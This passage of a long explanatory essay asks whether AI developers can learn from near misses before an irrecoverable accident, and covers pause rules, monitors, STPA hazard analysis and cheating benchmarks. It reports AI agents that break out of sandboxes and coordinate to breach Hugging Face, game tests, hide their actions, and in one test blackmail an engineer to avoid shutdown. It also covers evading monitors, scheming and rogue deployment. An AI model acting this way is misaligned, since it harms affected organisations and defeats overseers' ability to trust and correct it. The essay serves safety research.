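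Suppose that a pause costs $200,000 and a break-in costs $50 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 0.4 per cent, or one in 250. An engineer who is 99 per cent sure that some strange activity is harmless should still stop the test, because the remaining 1 per cent is above that threshold. Without a rule, the engineer would probably carry on, because colleagues would notice the delay at once and the accident would most likely never happen.

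Whether the rule would have stopped the test on 27 June depends on what counts as a false alert. The responders did find out what was causing the scanning. If an alert is false whenever the activity has an explanation, they could have cleared it well within 30 minutes and let the test run. The rule would have stopped the test only if an alert counts as true whenever agents have crossed a limit, even when staff understand why. The planned severity scale could settle which definition applies, because under it coordination between agents is a reason to call in senior people.

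False alarms could also lead people to treat the half-hour check as a formality. OpenAI could guard against this by having someone re-examine a sample of cleared alerts each month and count how many were real.

### Would the new monitor have prevented the breach?

OpenAI says that its current monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The company built the monitor after studying this incident, so this is partly a test on a case it already knew. The monitor may do less well on new kinds of behaviour.

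If the claim is right, the monitor would have paged OpenAI's responders around 10 July, a day before the breach. But they had known about the message board since 27 June, two weeks before the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers. They had already had at least two chances to stop the tests, and the page would have given them another. Whether they took it would have depended more on the pause rule and the people applying it than on the monitor.

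### Which warnings were clear at the time?

The pilots in the experiment judged a decision by its result. Readers of an accident report, who also know the result, can make the same mistake in reverse and fault a decision only because an accident followed. It helps to ask whether continuing would have been wrong even if no breach had followed. By that test, a warning was clear if staff knew that a barrier had failed, even if they could not have foreseen what agents would do next.

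| Warning | What OpenAI's staff knew | Clear at the time? | New rule that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two employees' emails, months earlier | The employees thought monitoring was inadequate | Clear about the weakness, vague about the danger | Monitoring during training and evaluation |
| Probing of Hugging Face, 13 May | Apparently nothing | No | The same monitoring, if it recognises such behaviour |
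| Message board and internet access, late May | One team saw both | Yes | Severity scale for passing events to senior staff |
| Network scanning, 27 June | Responders found its source and the message board | Yes | Pause unless staff can show the alert is false |
| Takeover of the package service, 5 July | Responders found an unauthorised administrator account | Yes | Named people to approve a restart, and stricter isolation |
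| Rise in serious messages during training | Nothing until after the breach | No, though OpenAI could have measured it | Thresholds for stepping in during training |

The late-May sighting is the most useful of these. Agents had reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent it, so a barrier had failed, and the team still had more than six weeks to act. They could have seen that something was wrong without imagining an attack on Hugging Face. Whether the law required OpenAI to report the event is a separate question, since the company could have acted on it without telling anyone outside.

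The decision of 27 June is easier to defend. The responders were probably under time pressure, the activity came from a hacking test, and they may not have known what the other team had seen in May. If they had known, they would have been aware of two failures of the same barrier in a month. The planned protocol would help if it makes one person responsible for comparing reports from different teams.

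By 5 July there was much less room for doubt. OpenAI treated the event as a serious compromise, and taking the service offline was the right response. The weak point was the restart two days later, when leaders still did not know about the message board. A rule about who may approve a restart will help only if that person must first see the findings from earlier alerts, and OpenAI has not said whether it will require this.

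OpenAI's plan largely fails to address two causes. It has no step for finding and removing impossible tasks before a test, although these dominated the message board. It also covers employees who detect a model misbehaving, but not those who think nobody is looking for misbehaviour, which was the complaint in the emails.

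## Can precursors teach enough when the first accident may be irrecoverable?

OpenAI could rewrite its procedures after the Hugging Face breach because the breach did limited damage. Developers would not get that chance after an irrecoverable accident, so they would have to learn enough beforehand from weaker systems. Some researchers doubt that they can, because the first system able to cause such an accident will have an option that no earlier system had.

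### The first critical try

The best-known version of this argument is in *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He argues that developers must get *alignment* (getting an AI system to pursue the aims they intend) right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. He accepts that they can first gather plenty of information from weaker systems.

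Developers train a system by watching what it does and correcting its mistakes. They can't correct mistakes that kill them, so the training has to happen while the system is too weak to be dangerous. Its good behaviour then has to carry over to much more dangerous conditions. A stronger system will have options that weaker ones lacked, so it may have problems nobody has seen before. Problems that an early fix suppressed may also come back.

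One such problem is a system that behaves well only to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky roughly guesses that this problem would appear about midway through the sequence of alignment problems. If so, about half of the problems would first appear after systems had begun to deceive their developers.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the argument at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, separates the time before AI could kill everyone from the time after. It compares testing a weak system to making a colleague called Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of a country. The townspeople could still beat Bob up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there would be poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

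Their example from physics is more worrying for anyone who relies on precursors. Newton's laws passed an enormous number of tests, yet they fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only advance warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator would have had to refuse permission for the flight because of that discrepancy, despite the laws' nearly perfect record. An analyst scoring anomalies by how close they came to disaster would probably have ranked it near the bottom.

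Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that a first critical try need not be frightening. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one, because a person killed by poison couldn't learn from the mistake, but the chance of poison is tiny. Engineers also get some difficult things right the first time. They managed the moon landing by working first on similar problems with lower stakes. Carlsmith thinks the core worry is that weaker AI systems won't be similar enough to the dangerous one for this approach to work. He adds that people wouldn't necessarily know when the first critical try was happening, and that more critical tries could follow it.

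### The case for learning in advance

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try. But he objects that Eliezer Yudkowsky often conflates this with a different claim, that developers can't learn about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot. Developers keep training their systems as the systems' abilities grow, so good behaviour doesn't have to survive one enormous jump. Training also rewards impressive results, which works against a system that holds back its abilities. He expects that before any system can do something catastrophic, others will have done something slightly less impressive.

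Christiano also concedes that people usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but a company can sell valuable AI products without solving alignment. Developers may therefore have lessons available that nothing forces them to learn. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for scientists.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Barak, 2025) gives a similar reply to the book. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues that AI abilities have grown continuously and that different skills pass the human level at different times. He therefore expects accidents of increasing size long before an AI could kill everyone. He admits that people might still explain these accidents away, but then they would have had many chances and missed them all. The events of 2026 fit this prediction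 so far.

Readers of Barak's post replied that however slowly AI improves, there is still a difference between failures that people can learn from and a failure that kills the people who would have learned. They and Barak can both be right, because gradual progress makes each new system more like the one before it, but the final step still depends on a method that nobody has tested in conditions where a failure could be irrecoverable.

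### How the risk adds up

If each precursor has the same escalation probability *p*, and the precursors are independent, the chance of surviving *k* of them without an accident is:

(1 − p)ᵏ

For ten precursors, this is about 90 per cent when *p* is 0.01 and about 3 per cent when *p* is 0.3. More capable systems may also be more dangerous when something goes wrong. Suppose that *p* doubles with each generation of models and that every generation has ten precursors:

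| Generation | Escalation probability | Chance of surviving this generation | Chance of surviving all generations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 82% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 66% | 49% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 43% | 21% |

If *p* had stayed at 0.01, the chance of surviving all 40 precursors would have been 67 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured an escalation probability for AI agents, but they show that danger can grow rapidly while the number of near misses stays steady.

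Developers can offset a rising *p* by reducing the number of precursors. The expected number of accidents in a generation is *k* × *p*, which is 0.1 in the first generation. If lessons from each generation halved the number of precursors in the next, the expected number would stay at 0.1 and the overall chance of survival would return to about 67 per cent. Halving precursors every generation would be a fine achievement in most industries. Christiano and Barak expect that developers can learn faster than this, or that *p* will grow slowly. Yudkowsky expects *p* to be close to 1 once a misaligned system is powerful enough, which would make the earlier rows of the table almost irrelevant.

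### Why a clean record proves little

A developer that has survived many precursors may conclude that *p* must be low. Statisticians have a quick way to check how low, called the *rule of three*. After *n* trials without an accident, the highest value of *p* that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly:

p ≈ 3/n

A developer needs about 3,000 clean runs to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a fix fails less than once in 1,000 times. After ten escapes that did no harm, the upper limit on the probability of escalation at the same confidence level is 26 per cent, so the true probability could still be one in four.

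The rule holds only if future trials resemble past ones. In the table, a developer that reached the fourth generation would have survived 30 precursors. If the developer had no other information, a standard formula would put the risk from the next one at 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent, but the real figure was 8 per cent. The estimate would be too low because the record came from older models, even though the calculation was correct.

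Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how demanding this becomes when the acceptable risk is very low. They took an example from civil aircraft, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁹) hours. Suppose that a program has run for a time *t* without failing and that nobody has any other reason to trust it. The chance that it will run for the same time again is:

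t/(t + t) = 1/2

To give a program even odds of running another billion hours without failure, an observer must either see it run that long without failure, which would take about 114,000 years, or have strong grounds for trusting it before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini found that someone who tests a program for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must more or less believe in those odds at the start.

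They also considered how much to trust a method based on its record. If a way of building software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. An alignment method that had worked on ten generations of models would have the same chance of failing on the next one, even if every generation posed an equally hard problem.

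AI developers can accumulate operating hours much faster than aircraft designers, since a million copies of an agent running at once would reach a billion hours in about six weeks. But all the copies would be running in conditions where an accident was survivable. Other engineers justify confidence in a new design by using well-tested theory, keeping the design simple and making small changes to products they already trust. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise credit theory and solid understanding when engineers succeed the first time, and they think AI research has too little of either.

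### Do small failures share causes with the large one?

BP learned little about explosions from the injuries at Texas City because the two had different causes. Yudkowsky's argument implies that today's AI failures could mislead developers in the same way. If a system tried to take over because it expected to succeed, failures of systems without that expectation would lack the crucial step.

One reply on Barak's post answers this well. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody tested it there, because the differences between the countries don't affect it. Critics need a reason to think that the power to take over would affect an AI's behaviour. They have one, since a system that could win would gain far more by breaking the rules than one that would certainly lose. But the system would also need aims that made winning attractive, and those might show up before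 it was able to win. For example, Anthropic found that its models were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The same tendency could cause both a break-in and something much worse.

An AI model's behaviour may change abruptly even when its ability changes smoothly. Littlewood and Strigini note that software usually fails when a particular, unexpected combination of events occurs, whereas a bridge fails under increasing load. Engineers can test a bridge at several loads and extrapolate, but they can't do this with most software. The comparison is inconclusive for AI models, because they are unusual software and researchers do find some smooth trends in their abilities.

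Developers could test the claim by writing down, after each generation of models, which failures they expect in the next and which fixes they expect to keep working. The predictions would need to be specific, since predicting only that models will still sometimes cheat would not help decide between the two views. Accurate predictions over several generations, including when agents received much more access, would favour Christiano and Barak. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if fixes kept failing at new levels of ability or old problems kept returning in new forms.

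### Could a capable system hide its precursors?

Every method of learning from precursors that engineers developed for reactors and refineries assumes that the equipment will not deceive its operators. The same is true of aircraft, although pilots and managers sometimes conceal events. A misaligned AI that understood its position, however, might do nothing suspicious until it could win. Researchers call it *scheming* when an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

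Christiano's point about training is a weaker answer here than it seems. Training may well remove systems that hide their abilities, because they do worse at their tasks, but a system that hides only its aims can still do every task well.

Barak thinks long concealment is unlikely for another reason. A model would have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Developers also replace models often, so a model that kept waiting would have to leave the takeover to a later model and care whether that one succeeded. A model that did not care might make an early attempt with a poor chance of success, which would warn people.

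A commenter described the case that would defeat Barak's argument. Suppose that scheming systems above some level of ability, X, can reliably avoid detection, that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y, and that the systems are willing to wait for one another. Developers could then study only schemers below X, which might differ in important ways from those clever enough to stay hidden. Between X and Y, developers would see fewer precursors, perhaps none, just as they would if their safety measures were working.

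The evidence of concealment so far is mixed, since the OpenAI agents that Greenblatt describes tried to fool an automatic scorer but seldom people.

A second, independent search of the records would help tell good behaviour from good concealment. Suppose a monitor detects 40 real incidents, and an audit of the same period finds 20, of which the monitor had caught 16. The monitor seems to catch 80 per cent of incidents, so there were probably about 50, about six of which escaped both searches. If audits of stronger models kept finding nothing that ordinary monitoring had missed, concealment would look less likely. A growing share of missed incidents would be a serious warning. The estimate fails if the same trick defeats both searches, so this method can't rule out perfect concealment, though it can reveal clumsier attempts.

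### Does fixing visible failures leave hidden ones?

Ordinary software has hidden faults even without any attempt to hide them. Programmers find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had reached. After 130 failures, it was 70 times that average. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

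A fault that appears once every 5,000 years is usually harmless if it is triggered only by chance. It is more worrying with an AI agent, because an agent looking for a way around a barrier may find the fault deliberately. Fixes can also add faults. Littlewood and Strigini say that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad fix could do, and that running the program for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

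Training creates a further difficulty, because penalising a kind of misbehaviour may remove only the signs by which developers recognised it and leave its cause. A comment on Barak's post describes a scenario in which developers catch and correct scheming systems many times, improving their monitoring each time, but miss one thought in which the last system decides to wait. They would discover the gap only when the system could really take over, when it would be too late to repeat the test.

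Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) argues that developers of early, roughly human-level systems should use several safeguards to catch a misaligned model and correct it, even if they haven't solved alignment. This seems sensible while a missed failure is survivable, but it answers the sceptics only if the safeguards still work on systems that are better at evading them.

Developers can get better evidence about a fix by testing it with a measure they did not use in training. If the misbehaviour disappears on that measure too, they have probably removed the cause. The model has probably just learned to pass the test if the misbehaviour disappears only on the measure they trained against. It also matters whether the problem returns in later models.

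The AI company Mechanize, in an essay reproduced as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, accuses the sceptics of accepting no evidence at all, and Barak has a similar complaint. But commenters under his post did name some results that would matter to them. One asked for almost no failures on safety tests that are within current models' abilities. Another warned that researchers who aim to drive a failure rate to zero will treat any reduction as progress, even if the remaining failures are the dangerous ones. This warning is reasonable if it means only that a low rate needs the kind of independent check described above, but it would be unfair to developers if it meant that neither a high rate nor a low rate could count in their favour.

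### Is there time to act on a warning?

Even a clear warning is useless if the accident comes before anyone can respond. Christiano is optimistic about learning but fairly pessimistic about having time to respond. He thinks AI could go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it within years, possibly months. He also thinks there may be no "fire alarm" that convinces everyone, and that a catastrophe could look like a sudden coup. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* adds that predictable, gradual improvement could still end in a jump to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

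A lesson arrives in time only if:

time to notice + time to investigate + time to fix < time until the next dangerous system

Anthropic took about four months to notice the first of its model's visa applications. Suppose that an investigation takes two more months and a tested fix another three. If a much more capable model arrives every six months, the fix for an incident at one model's release comes halfway through the life of the next. Developers can have even less time to learn from a precursor. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure only weeks before they breached Hugging Face.

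AI could also speed up the response. Christiano expects that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they can greatly speed up alignment research too. Clymer (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, suggests that each generation of trustworthy AI could align a slightly more capable successor, so that no system has to align one vastly more intelligent than itself. But commenters objected that Clymer assumes the first system is trustworthy, which is much of what developers need to show. An error in the first system could also pass to all its successors faster than people could check them.

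How much time there is depends partly on the route to disaster. Carlsmith distinguishes four:

- one AI agent could take over alone;
- several agents could do it if they coordinated;
- many agents could do it by seeking power at around the same time, without coordinating;
- many agents could do it by seeking power separately over a long period.

People would have the most time if agents caused trouble one at a time, because they could notice and correct one before the next acted. They would have the least time if a single system could overpower everyone else, but Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent this by making sure that no system ever becomes that powerful. He considers coordination among many agents harder to prevent, since people will probably use some AI agents to restrain others. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face show that agents in separate sandboxes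 can already coordinate on a smaller scale.

Current systems are still some distance from a takeover, but that distance is hard to measure. For the study described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. This conclusion covers only minimal deployments, and running undetected for a while is far easier than taking over the world. It is still a step towards a takeover, and METR reported it before the events of July.

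Companies could settle much of this disagreement with dates they already have. For each serious precursor, they could list when it happened, when staff noticed it and when a tested fix was in use, then compare the time from the event to the fix with the time between major increases in ability. If responses were getting faster relative to those increases, Barak's confidence would look justified. If they were falling behind, developers would need to slow their releases even if he were right about everything else.

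### Trial and error, or trial without error?

Safety researchers argued about this problem long before modern AI. On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a letter to *American Scientist* attacking the idea that society should permit only technologies guaranteed against error. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argues that people learn by making mistakes and correcting them. First models are rarely reliable, and fewer trials leave more of their faults uncorrected. He writes that the steam engine would never have met a requirement for guaranteed safety against error.

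Wildavsky contrasted *anticipation*, preventing harm before it occurs, with *resilience*, recovering from harm that nobody foresaw. He wanted a balance with plenty of resilience, partly because conceivable dangers are endless and guarding against all of them would use up the resources needed for recovery. In his letter, he wrote, "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left," and offered this as a reason to rely less on anticipation. Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same difficulty but conclude that nobody should build the system without a good enough theory.

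Wildavsky did make exceptions. A year before the letter, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that where the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thought resilience was usually better. His general case for trial and error therefore gives little support for using it where an accident would be irrecoverable, and is a better argument against treating every AI product as if it could cause such an accident.

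The political scientist Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and the crews of American aircraft carriers. These organisations could not rely on trial and error, because one bad enough error might end the enterprise. *Organizing for Reliability*, a history of this research, describes the interest in groups for which "the first error was the last trial". Such groups learn from rehearsals, constant checking and small mistakes that people report at once, rather than from large errors.

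La Porte's examples show that an organisation can keep a dangerous activity safe for years without learning from fresh disasters, but not that it could have become safe without any. Naval pilots had crashed for decades before researchers visited the carriers, and air traffic controllers had learned from accidents such as the crash of TWA Flight 514. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) also criticise La Porte's school for confusing reliability with safety. An agent that completes every task it receives is highly reliable, but it is dangerous when a task is harmful.

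The best evidence for La Porte's side would be an organisation that adopted a new and very hazardous technology, learned only from rehearsals and small mistakes, and never had a major accident. The organisation would also need a long enough record to satisfy the rule of three. Few organisations could meet both conditions.

### What nuclear power shows

Nuclear power is weak evidence that an industry can learn enough from precursors before its first serious accident. The NRC has spent decades learning from precursors to core damage, but it set up its precursor programme only after Three Mile Island. The risk at American reactors then fell sharply, and nobody can say how much of that came from studying precursors and how much from the shock of the accident. Engineers could also study all the industry's core-damage accidents afterwards.

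Nuclear engineers did at least learn about a worse accident from one that they could survive. Core damage is a precursor to a large release of radiation, which the containment building prevented at Three Mile Island. The sceptics' argument would be much weaker if AI were likely to have a similarly survivable accident before an irrecoverable one.

That depends on how often the two kinds of accident occur. If major accidents that people can recover from happen at a rate *r*, and irrecoverable ones at a rate *i*, the chance that the first major accident is irrecoverable is:

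i/(i + r)

The chance is 1 in 10 if recoverable accidents are nine times as common as irrecoverable ones, and 1 in 2 if the two are equally common. Barak's view implies that the odds are better than a constant ratio suggests, because *i* would stay near zero while systems were weak, giving developers time to learn from smaller accidents. But a system that deliberately waited until it could win would not cause a recoverable accident of the same kind first. Developers might then learn a great deal from accidents with other causes and still have no experience with this kind when it happened.

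## Can developers produce the lessons without waiting for an incident?

Some kinds of AI accident may happen without a smaller one first. Developers can still learn about them by working out in advance how a system could become dangerous, and by provoking failures in tests designed to keep the harm small.

### Hazard analysis before an accident

Nancy Leveson's method for investigating accidents, CAST, has a counterpart for analyzing a system before an accident happens, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent can read confidential code and browse the web, and the staff do not know whether they can trust it.

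The analyst first names the *losses*, the outcomes that the people concerned would find unacceptable. Mylius lists six for the company, including stolen code, fines and slower research, and focuses on stolen code. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to each loss, such as the agent sending confidential data to outsiders. Reversing a hazard gives a first constraint, here that the agent must not send such data to outsiders.

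To find out who has to enforce that constraint, the analyst draws a control structure, which is a diagram of who instructs whom that is also used in CAST. In Mylius's example, the diagram includes the agent, the monitors that check its work, a human auditor, and a team that can shut everything down.

The analyst then takes each instruction on the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA has four standard answers, shown here for the instruction to shut the agent down:

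| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent is sending code out, and the team leaves it running |
| Someone gives it when they should not | The team shuts the agent down although no code has left |
| It comes at the wrong time | The team waits until after the agent has tried to send code out |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The agent stays off long after the team has fixed the problem |

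A diagram with 24 instructions would produce 96 such questions. Most will have dull answers, but an analyst who works through them all is less likely to overlook an interesting one. The list includes unnecessary shutdowns because they slow research, which is also a loss.

Finally, the analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen. In one of Mylius's scenarios, the team detects an attempt to send code out but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish an important project. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. A constraint addressing that lack of authority might allow the person on call to stop any agent without asking a research manager.

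Mylius published this analysis ten months before the Hugging Face breach, which led OpenAI to promise a written protocol on who may pause a test.

### What STPA found, and what it can miss

Mylius compared the results with an earlier sketch of a *safety case* for the same imaginary agent. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. STPA identified several causes that the sketch had not made explicit. For example, the agent might persuade the human auditor to approve something suspicious. The software that clears the agent's memory between tasks might also have a bug, which nobody would notice because nothing checks that the memory is empty. Most of these causes involve people, management or missing information as well as faulty technology.

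The comparison favoured STPA because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. For a fairer test, two teams could analyse the same real system by different methods, and a third could check both lists of causes against the following year's incidents.

The best evidence from practice that Mylius cites is a trial at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and Google judged that finding them at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for so little work, but Google made the judgement after the incidents, when it was easier to see which defects mattered.

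AI companies mostly look for hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. According to Mylius, none had described a systematic method in its published safety framework by 2025. The frameworks consist largely of "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises specific safeguards once its models reach a given level of ability. STPA could help companies choose those safeguards, but it does not estimate how likely any scenario is. Mylius thinks expert judgement may be the best available guide when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe.

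STPA also depends on a good diagram. OpenAI's agents used a service for fetching software packages as a message board. An analyst who had drawn that service as a one-way supply of packages would have had no reason to ask what happens when agents leave messages in it.

### Three attempts to act before an accident

Scientists have sometimes assessed a danger or written rules before any harm occurred. In 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations soon convinced most of them that it could not. The best-known written version, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, so it could not have been the basis for going ahead with the test.

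They compared the energy that the reaction would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation, because the reaction could spread only if the release was greater. They chose assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the losses were greater. Even so, they recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. No nuclear explosion since then has ignited the atmosphere.

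Physicists could settle this question on paper because it depended on a few quantities, and they could use pessimistic values for the unknown ones. A calculation can still leave out something important. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in March 1954, assumed that one form of lithium in it would add almost nothing to the explosion. It added so much that the bomb released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

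Biologists had less theory to rely on when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some of these experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume them. They agreed to match containment to the estimated risk and to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its funding.

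No known epidemic or other disaster followed, but that could mean either that the rules worked or that the danger was small. Researchers found some direct evidence in the late 1970s, when they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria inside a maximum-containment laboratory and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Results like this helped justify relaxing the rules.

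NASA's attempt was less successful. It quarantined the crews of Apollo 11, 12 and 14 for about three weeks in case they had brought back microbes from the Moon. But when Apollo 11 came down in the Pacific in July 1969, the recovery team opened the capsule at sea, which released cabin air. At the laboratory in Houston, protective equipment leaked, and workers exposed to lunar material had to join the quarantine. The Moon turned out to have no life, and NASA dropped the precaution after Apollo 14.

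The leaks in the Apollo quarantine are good evidence that it would not have contained lunar microbes, even though it never had to. Developers can likewise test a sandbox without using a dangerous agent, by asking engineers to try to get a harmless program out of it.

AI developers have no equation like the one for burning air. They are also harder to coordinate than the biologists, many of whom depended on the same funder, or the Apollo programme, which one government agency ran. Asilomar's approach would probably transfer best. It began with strong containment and relaxed it as evidence accumulated.

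### Provoking failures on purpose

Analysts can conclude that an agent might cheat, but they need tests to find out how often it does. The usual method is to set a task in which cheating is possible and tempting, then count how many times the agent cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes planting loopholes in computing tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

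The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, on 1 December 2026. It gives cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the lowest and highest rates, and the table shows a selection from across the range.

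| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

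Google's models appear near the top and at the bottom of the table, so a company's name is a poor guide to how its agents behave. The differences also suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But an average can hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 per cent, and a customer whose work resembled that scenario would have a much less reliable agent than its ranking suggests.

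Other tests reflect less well on the leading models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five of them on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

A small change in a test's wording can also decide the result. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra played chess to show its own "ability". Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. After Hoang defined the test as a measure of the model's own reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five games. Some apparent cheating may therefore come from a reasonable reading of vague instructions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check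 the items for vague wording.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

At OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes helped one another cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents from writing code just to pass that test and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish.

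Agents working alone rarely broke the rule. Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained a cheating program marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The agents seem to have copied accepted cheats both because acceptance suggested that cheating was allowed and because the cheats showed them how to do it. Vaid separated these reasons by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34 per cent) still cheated. Detecting a cheat is therefore not enough to prevent further cheating if other agents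 can still read it.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if it was marked as accepted in the record. A second warning reduced cheating further in a separate experiment with a single unlabelled cheat, where 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

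Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. Without warnings, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent.

These results suggest rules that a developer could adopt before any accident. Vaid recommends accepting a program only after it has passed hidden tests, and ensuring that warnings reach the team before then. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would also make sense, although Vaid has not tested this.

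The experiments have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about 80 per cent of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found the opposite pattern in older models, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

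It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Starting each task with a fresh agent may therefore prevent much of the carry-over, at least in programming.

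### Do lessons from staged failures carry over?

A developer who finds a failure in a test can train the model not to repeat it, but the model may learn only to behave well in that test. Researchers at Anthropic encountered this problem after some of their models, in a test set at a fictional company, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting this. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three fictional tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

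| Training material | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Examples of a model behaving well in similar cases | 30 million tokens | 15% |
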